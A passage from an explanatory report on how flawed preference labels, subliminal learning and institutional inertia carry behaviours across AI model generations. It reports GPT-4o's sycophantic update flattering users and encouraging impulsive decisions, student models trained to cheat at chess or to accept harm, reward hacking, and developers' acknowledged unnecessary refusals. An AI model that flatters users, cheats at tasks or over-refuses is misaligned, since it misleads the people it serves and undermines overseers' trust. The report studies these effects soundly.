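| HH-RLHF | Which of two replies a worker preferred | 39.0% | not tested |
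| SHP | Which of two comments got more votes | 47.8% | not tested |

The gap between 1.4 and 39 percent probably reflects the kind of label more than the care people took. Pan and colleagues treat each reply as a separate item, and the 321,600 items they count in HH-RLHF are about twice the number of comparisons. But a worker who picks one reply over another isn't calling it good, and many of the chosen replies that Chehbouni and colleagues read were harmful, so a tool that sees only the winning reply may reasonably predict that it lost. SHP's rate is close to half, which is about what one would expect if a comment read alone gives almost no clue to whether it won. The three datasets with low rates contain a rating for each reply, which a tool can predict much more easily.

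*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to predict people's preferences. The probe was 5 to 15 points less accurate when it classified a single reply as a winner or loser than when it compared two replies. That gap is large, but too small to explain the whole difference between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

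A reward model's disagreement with a label doesn't show that the label is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues chose a reward model that matches human preferences well and got similar results with a second one, but reward models are trained on preference labels and can learn the same mistakes. Some disagreements also involve nearly identical replies, where either choice is acceptable. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses a narrower test for HH-RLHF that excludes toss-ups and counts a label as flipped only if the chosen reply is fundamentally inferior. This test should produce a lower figure.

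The highest estimates come from a task with a definite answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked people's choices between movements of a simulated robot hand against the formula that defines success at the task. The choices contradicted the formula 60 percent of the time in one dataset and 55 percent in another. Random guesses would contradict it about half the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 60 percent. People may have been looking for something the formula doesn't reward, such as natural-looking movement.

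A low rate of flagged labels doesn't guarantee that the labels are good. Cleanlab flags labels that are hard to predict from the others, and judges who faithfully applied a bad guideline would produce very predictable labels. If every worker in 2022 had always preferred the evasive reply, Cleanlab would have flagged few of those choices.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Another way to look for bad labels is to check whether people rate similar items consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets in which people rate single items from 0 to 100. The items are chatbot replies in PRISM and prompts, rated for harmfulness, in PluriHarms. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By that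 measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no opinion and gave a number because the task required one. Another 14 involved questions that a person could reasonably see in two ways. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

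Wording also affected harm ratings for dangerous requests. One person gave a rating of 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded prompt for much the same thing.

Contradictions like these didn't cancel out the way random slips would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer who averaged everyone's ratings would therefore get a more permissive standard that no one chose.

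The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. The PluriHarms comparison also rests on only seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. They also note that consistency checks can't catch someone who misunderstands the task in the same way every time, for example by taking "helpful" to mean only "informative".

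Nobody can run the same check on most of the better-known preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, because they rarely contain two judgments of the same reply by the same person.

### One model as the judge

AI feedback removes some of this inconsistency by having a model do the judging. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, is one of the best-known public examples. *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, the paper that introduced it, reports more than a million pieces of feedback from GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations. Human workers apply many slightly different standards, while GPT-4 applied roughly the same one each time, so any error in how it treated a kind of request would recur wherever such requests appeared.

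Turning the scores into preference labels discards more information. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the common method, in which each prompt has four replies, the highest-scoring one becomes the "chosen" reply, and a random one of the other three becomes the "rejected" reply. The resulting label is the same whether a 9 beat an 8 or a 2.

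GPT-4 rated the replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions, but gave no separate score for safety. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the recorded choice 73.0 and 74.6 percent of the time. A third, trained to judge safety, agreed only 45.2 percent of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. One safety scorer is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with the labels containing a particular trade-off between helping and avoiding harm. A developer who trains on them adopts that trade-off, perhaps unknowingly.

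UltraFeedback also contained plainer errors, in which bad replies had received the highest possible score, 10. Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, noticed them in late 2023 when it sorted the chosen replies by score. GPT-4 had written a critique to go with each score, and the critiques of these replies were highly negative. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, and reported it to the dataset's creators.

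By then, a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had already used the scores to train Zephyr-7B-beta. The training needed only the scores, so it did not use the sentences that would have exposed the fault.

Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, with the same recipe as Zephyr but different labels. Argilla chose the preferred replies by the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings instead of the overall score, which changed the choice for about half the prompts. Notus, released on December 1, 2023, won 91.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat ability, against 90.6 percent for Zephyr. On another test, MT-Bench, it scored 7.30 out of 10 against Zephyr's 7.34.

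The fault reached a trained model, but we have little sign that it made the model much worse. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2,000 bad scores, because Argilla replaced the whole scoring method. It suggests that overall benchmarks are a poor way to notice bad labels, since half the winners changed and the results hardly moved. Argilla found the problem by reading individual examples alongside GPT-4's reasons.

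### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback from ordinary users can also be misleading. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

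The users who pressed the buttons presumably liked the replies they marked. The mistake was to treat liking a reply in the moment as a good measure of whether it served the person well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before the launch partly missed the problem for the same reason. The company compared the new model with the old one among a small group of users, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model did well on this test of approval because it had been trained to win approval. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

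OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

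By the definition in the first section, this judgment was never locked in. OpenAI rejected it as soon as it saw the results, and could easily reverse it because the previous model still existed and was only one update old. Anthropic could not do the same in 2022 because the preference for evasive replies was in the labels from the start, so there was no earlier version without it. A subtler change than the one in GPT-4o might have lasted much longer, since the update had done well on OpenAI's measurements and the problem became clear only after the public used the model. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a launch even if the measurements look good.

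Restoring the old model also left the feedback in place. OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How long old labels stay in use

No single owner can withdraw a public dataset from everyone, and researchers were still training on old ones in 2026. *TPMM-DPO*, from May, uses the helpfulness portion of the four-year-old HH-RLHF as its main source of training and test data. *PLC-DPO*, from August, trains mainly on UltraFeedback, keeping the labels as provided, and also includes the original HH-RLHF in its experiments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, from March, uses the version of UltraFeedback that trained Zephyr, along with a collection of Reddit summaries from 2020.

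A dataset can stay in use after a better version is released. HH-Golden takes prompts from HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred replies with better ones, and *PLC-DPO* trains on both datasets as separate tests of its method. A team that wants to avoid the faulty scores in UltraFeedback has to know about them and check which version it has downloaded.

Researchers sensibly keep using old data because they can compare a new training method with earlier ones only if all the methods use the same labels. Many of the resulting models are experiments that few people will ever talk to. But Djuhera and colleagues describe UltraFeedback and similar collections as essential building blocks for many open models, which people can download and use. Argilla says UltraFeedback was used to train Tulu, another family of open models, as well as Zephyr and Notus.

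Old labels can also become the standard for judging new work. Pan and colleagues chose HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF for their experiments because Cleanlab had flagged few of their labels, and they treated those labels as correct when measuring how well a reward model had learned. That is reasonable for a study of random errors, but a reward model that copied a consistent GPT-4 mistake would score higher for it. Tests that use a model specification as the answer key have the same problem.

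The companies behind the leading models don't publish their preference data, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens in commercial systems, how old the labels are, or whether anyone has rechecked them.

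## What does a model inherit when it is trained on its predecessors' outputs?

A preference label compares two replies, and in most datasets a model wrote both. A new model trained on these replies, or on any other text from an earlier model, can pick up the earlier model's habits, including some that nobody judged.

### Where the text comes from and where it enters

Good human text is scarce in some fields and expensive to commission, while a model can write as much as a developer wants. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives scarcity as one reason for training on model text and distillation as another. In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers and can become capable without the full cost of training from scratch. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), practitioners already train on the outputs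 of strong competing models.

Earlier models' outputs can enter training at nearly every stage. According to Forethought, companies that save a model's successful answers can mix them into the pretraining data or into the data that prepares the next model for reinforcement learning. Developers also use model replies as targets in supervised fine-tuning and as the candidates that judges compare in preference data. A large collection of web text now also includes chatbot replies that people have posted, along with writing about chatbots. Developers can trace and delete text they generated themselves, but they can't easily do this with web pages, which rarely show whether a person or a model wrote them.

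### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented example of a habit growing across model generations, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) explains why this happened.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to have those words included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time, and nobody found the cause for months.

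Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions included the direction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

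OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. OpenAI hadn't meant to reward goblins, but the reward favored playful language, which presumably included creature metaphors.

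That does not explain the one-third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, although only Nerdy replies earned the reward. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the tic more common, some of the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on those examples makes the tic more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

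OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but this could only help models it trained afterward. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning them. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.

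This case doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 inherited from older text. Its fine-tuning data contained mentions of goblins, but its own reinforcement learning may also have used the faulty reward, since OpenAI had not yet discovered the problem. OpenAI doesn't report comparing a model trained on the old outputs with one trained without them, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recreated one part of the story, the spread of a habit from one set of instructions to others. The researchers trained two small models to say "goblin" in every answer under one system prompt, then tested them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" but spread little from some more unusual prompts. In all, they trained 120 versions of the models, covering four behaviors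 and 15 training prompts. A behavior generally spread further when its training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). Zhao and colleagues suggest that a default persona underlies all the others, so training that changes it changes the others too.

A model's training history also affects how widely a new behavior spreads. When researchers first trained a model on one behavior with no system prompt, a second behavior that they then trained under a special prompt spread more widely than it otherwise would have. This could make habits harder to contain in commercial models, which go through many rounds of training.

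### What would differ for a moral judgment?

The goblin mentions were a quirk of style. If the faulty reward had instead favored advice to break off contact with difficult relatives, neither a word count nor a search of the fine-tuning data would have found the pattern, because no single word marks such advice. OpenAI had some trouble even with creature words, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Advice to break off contact is also legitimate in some cases, so filtering would require judging each reply, and a developer would probably give that job to a model that might share the leaning.

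Users would also be slower to complain. A goblin in an answer about tax is strange on its own, but a person who gets one piece of family advice has nothing to compare it with. Some would like the advice and give it a thumbs-up.

Developers watch moral behavior more closely than vocabulary. OpenAI had no rule or test for goblins before they appeared, but it has a long specification and hundreds of test prompts covering how its models should treat people. OpenAI might notice a moral error sooner than it noticed the goblins if the error broke one of those rules, but it would have no such check on questions the rules leave open.

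### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A filter for creature words works only if the habit is visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through text unrelated to it, a phenomenon they called subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student was a fresh copy of the same original model, without the prompt about the animal. For comparison, they trained another student on lists from a teacher with no such prompt. They then asked both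 students to name their favorite animal.

The results mostly matched the original ones. Students named the teacher's favorite animal more often, although they had seen only numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tried actors and politicians. When the teacher's favorite was Donald Trump, one student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the comparison student. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at telling the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.50.

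The original explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Raising the teacher's b to 2 increases its liking for owls and also changes its number answer from 2 to 3. The student starts with both weights at 1 and trains only to match the teacher's number answer. Training raises the two weights equally, because they affect the answer equally, and stops when both reach 1.5. The student now gives the same number as the teacher, and its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.5 even though its training included no questions about animals.

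If a different student's liking for owls depended on a third weight that number questions don't use, the student could match the teacher's numbers perfectly without that liking changing. Real models have billions of weights, but the theory behind the original experiment is similar. Under suitable conditions, a training step that brings a student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

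Student models do not always pick up a teacher's preferences from its outputs. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama-3 students barely changed, although its method could roughly reconstruct the teacher's prompt from the same data. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students trained on news summaries picked up a preference for whales almost every time but none for giraffes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text can destroy the signal.

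Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in about 50 percent under the system prompt used during training, but in only 13 percent with an empty one.

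Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect while fine-tuning a whole model, though a very small one. They also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting point, using thousands of students from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

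| What the teacher and student had in common | Students affected | Typical gain among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, pretraining data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
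| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal is in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 percent.

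If a commercial developer builds several releases from one pretrained model, each starts close to the last, and the strong form of the effect could apply. A newly pretrained model starts from a different point, so hidden transfer from its predecessor should be much weaker.

### From owls to behavior

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a teacher can pass on traits more complicated than a fondness for owls, which a one-line prompt can produce. One teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher was altered so that it tried to cheat in every game of computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without the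 training.

Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone. In another experiment, training on the text alone failed to teach a new numerical skill. The teacher and student always started from the same model.

Written reasoning can transmit a tendency more openly. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on problems and kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated. They trained a model on the reasoning from those attempts, without the instruction to cheat, and it still learned to cheat more often, probably because the original model had kept considering cheating in its reasoning, even though its final answers were honest. In another experiment, models learned a teacher's positive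 attitude toward some target from its answers, even though other models that knew the target had filtered the data.

A judge model can pass on its traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write lists of numbers and had a judge model, prompted to love a certain animal, choose between them. Training on these choices made the neutral model more likely to pick that animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The researchers calculated the choices from the judge's internal probabilities, so an ordinary AI judge, which only states a verdict, might transmit less.

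Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a moral judgment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to put a task ahead of possible harm to people and the other to avoid the harm. On a separate test with similar scenarios, the first avoided the harmful option 25 percent of the time and the second 56 percent. Both then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

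They trained small models from other companies or of older generations on these answers. The students improved at the questions, as intended, and also acquired their teacher's attitude to harm:

| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% |

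These gaps are nearly as large as the gap between the teachers. Neither the teachers nor the students differed consistently on the usual tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the two sets of answers equally safe.

At about 2 percent of the positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training reduced the gap by 28 percent for one student and 64 percent for the other, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teacher was a Mistral model. The researchers had trained all the teachers to have unusually strong attitudes, so two ordinary versions of one company's model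 would probably differ less.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar effect for political and social opinions. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and fine-tuned models on mixtures of those answers. Models that favored one group passed that preference on to smaller student models, including ones from other model families, through data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

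Their models also exaggerated the mixtures. If 70 percent of the training examples gave one group's answer to a question, the model tended to give that answer to more than 70 percent of rewordings of such questions. This nearly stopped when the models reasoned before answering. If a developer trained each new model on answers the previous one gave without reasoning, a moderate majority could become a large one after a few rounds, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

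### The argument for direct inertia

Forethought calls it "direct inertia" when a model passes its behavior to a later one without anyone choosing this. Forethought's main argument is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and that training it to give a certain answer makes it more like the kind of writer who would give that answer. Training a model on an older model's text would therefore make it resemble the older model generally, including on topics the text never mentions. Forethought compares this to a biographer getting to know someone by reading everything they wrote, though models read far more of their predecessors' text than any biographer could read of one person's.

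Web pages might work in a similar way. Forethought describes experiments in which models trained on stories about misbehaving AI systems behaved worse themselves, and later training removed most but not all of the effect. Descriptions of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" might influence models with those names even more strongly. To study the question, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents it had written about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

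Forethought also raises objections to its own argument. Companies select most of this text because it solved a problem, and they can easily replace the examples they chose to demonstrate good behavior, which they probably keep track of. Well-defined behaviors that are easy to notice shouldn't be hard to change either, because a company can write training data that shows the opposite. Forethought expects abstract attitudes to be harder to change, as well as goals that require a model to behave consistently across many situations.

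Most of the experiments fit this division. OpenAI could find and filter creature words, whereas *Imprinting* found an attitude to harm in correct science answers that contained nothing obvious to remove. However, most of the experiments used small models, and a company would normally do much more training afterward, which may or may not remove an inherited attitude.

### Model collapse is a different effect

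Model collapse is the gradual decline in quality when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare content tends to disappear early. Suppose 1 percent of answers to some question take an unusual view, and each model trains on 100 answers sampled from the previous model. The chance that a sample contains no unusual answer is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Once the view disappears, later models can't recover it without outside data.

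According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when each generation trains only on model text, and keeping a high enough share of human text is critical for avoiding it. Developers usually keep their old data, so much of the work since 2024 has examined what happens when model text accumulates alongside human text. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data can give very different results from replacing it, but prevents collapse only under certain conditions. The question is still open. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some studies in which errors level off as data accumulate and others concluding that accumulation only delays collapse.

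Collapse, which removes things that earlier models rarely wrote, and inheritance, which preserves things they wrote often or in a distinctive way, could both narrow a model's moral judgments. An uncommon but sensible view about when to break a promise might disappear because few answers expressed it, even if nobody judged it wrong. Adding human text would bring such views back, but it might not outweigh an attitude that appears throughout the model text.

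### Which judgments are likeliest to persist?

A trait that passes only from model to model should usually fade. The chess student's teacher cheated more than an ordinary model, and the student acquired about 53 percent of that excess. If every later generation acquired 53 percent of the previous one's excess, the cheating rate would be only about 4 percentage points above normal after five generations. Similarly, in feedback loops between people and AI, early errors die out if each round passes on less error than it received.

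A judgment lasts only if something renews it. The faulty reward renewed the goblin habit until OpenAI removed it. Old preference labels, an AI judge that applies the same standard to every generation, or a developer that never questions the standard could likewise renew a moral judgment. Majority opinions may also renew themselves, since Liu's models exaggerated the mixtures they learned from.

Narrow, visible habits are easier to remove, but they can last longer than one might expect. OpenAI took about four months to find the source of the goblins after first measuring them, and by then the next model was already in training. Once OpenAI knew the cause, it could delete the reward and search the data for a few words.

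The judgments most likely to persist are probably those that most of a model's answers share and no test measures, such as how much risk to other people is acceptable to finish a task, or how readily to send someone to a professional instead of answering. They appear often enough to survive when training on a predecessor's outputs drops rare content, and they are hard to find by searching for particular words. People who have used several generations of the same chatbot may also come to see such a judgment as normal, so nobody asks where it came from.

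## Why can a mistake that everyone sees still be hard to change?

Some mistakes last even after the developer has admitted them. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed unnecessary refusals and preachy answers among the faults it was still working on. Anthropic had described a similar fault in its own models in 2022. In October 2026, a year and a half after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes company announcements.

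A developer may not know how to fix such a mistake without causing another, since a model that learns to refuse less may also help with things it shouldn't. In other cases, the developer knows how to fix the mistake but holds back because the change would be expensive or unpopular. Forethought traces this reluctance to the company itself, the people who use its models, and the wider public. Similarly, before overruling a precedent, the US Supreme Court weighs reliance, meaning how far people have arranged their affairs around the old rule.

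### Inside the company

Many people have to agree on a model specification. Forethought's list of them includes the company's alignment, legal and training teams, its leadership and board, customers and outside groups. A company that wants a substantial change has to consult many of them again. It may also have adapted its training methods to the general form of its specification, so Anthropic could find it hard to switch to a more rule-based document, and OpenAI to a more character-based one. The people who wrote the current version may be attached to it and demand stronger evidence to change a passage than they did to adopt it.

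Risk is probably the most defensible reason for leaving a specification alone. People have tested the current version in billions of conversations, so the company knows roughly where it goes wrong, but a rewritten version could fail in ways nobody expects.

This caution can keep a known flaw in place indefinitely, even if each decision looks sensible. Suppose a flaw does 10 units of harm a month. A rewrite would remove it but has a 1 percent chance of causing an unforeseen failure that does 2,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 20 units. A manager who looks only one month ahead will keep the flaw every month, because 10 is less than 20. Over a year the flaw does 120 units of harm, six times the expected harm of the rewrite.

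Courts would not normally count these costs as reliance, which concerns the people who live under a rule rather than those who write it.

Forethought expects all this to limit companies to small, gradual changes. OpenAI made a larger change in October 2026, when it reorganized the whole Model Spec. But its models did not yet fully reflect the new version, so the document may have been easier to change than the models.

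Institutional caution could matter most if AI systems began improving one another very quickly. Forethought imagines a model's intelligence doubling every week for two or three months. With many urgent decisions to make, the people in charge would probably keep the existing specification as the safe default, perhaps without noticing that they had made a choice. The resulting system would then follow rules written for a much weaker one.

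AI help with the rewriting might prevent this, but Forethought gives two reasons for doubt. AI may remain better at tasks with a clear measure of success, and it is hard to measure whether a specification has improved. People who suspected the AI was working against them would also be unwise to let it edit its own rules.

### Users, developers and the public

People get used to how a chatbot behaves and may object to a change in either direction. If it starts refusing more requests, many users will think the company is overreaching, and if it starts refusing fewer, others will call the company irresponsible.

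Software built around a model's behavior is harder to adjust than people's opinions. Many companies build products that send requests to another company's model through its API. A homework app, for example, might pass children's questions to a model without filtering them, because the model already refuses blatantly harmful requests. If the model's developer made it more permissive, the app's owner and every other company that had made the same assumption would need to add a filter. Forethought compares such assumptions to technical standards like the web's error codes, which persist because so many other programs depend on them. This dependence is the closest parallel to reliance in law.

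Public expectations can discourage change even where nobody has built anything that depends on the old behavior. If a specification is well known, people will ask whom each revision favors, much as sports fans do when a league adjusts its rules. Forethought thinks this pressure would grow if fewer companies could train leading models, if specifications became politically divisive, or if regulators became confident that current practice was best. The pressure is more like a court's worry that overruling a precedent will look political than its concern for people who have relied on that precedent.

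### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice

In August 2025, OpenAI learned how strong its users' habits were. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT the same day. The next day, the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

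| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| August 8, 2025 | Agreed to let subscribers to the Plus plan keep GPT-4o |
| August 12, 2025 | Restored GPT-4o for all paying users |
| August 15, 2025 | Made GPT-5 warmer after users called it too reserved |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again |
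| October 14, 2026 | Announced that the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o would leave the API in January 2027 |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record most of the August changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the August 8 concession in a post that Willison (2025) reprinted. He added that the company would watch usage to decide how long to offer older models. In September, OpenAI also postponed retiring an older voice mode because some users found it special.

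*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first withdrawal. About 13 percent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Lai concludes that taking away the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, but cautions that the analysis can show only associations. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

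Altman conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*), but ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice when OpenAI removed it.

OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o the second time because it had improved its newer models' personality and their help with creative work, which users had said they valued in GPT-4o, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, since people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1 percent may be a large group, because OpenAI had reported more than 700 million weekly users the previous September.

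Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

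Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and the number of posts peaked around the second withdrawal. OpenAI had reversed the first withdrawal after a smaller protest, but it did not reverse the second, probably because most users had moved on by February and the remaining campaigners, however active, represented fewer customers. If so, most users lost their old habits within six months, once OpenAI offered a replacement they accepted.

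Part of GPT-4o's manner survived, though. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The warmer GPT-5 of August 2025 used acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start", and OpenAI's tests found it no more sycophantic than the colder version. A model's manner can therefore outlast the model because customers ask for it, even if later models don't inherit it directly through training data.

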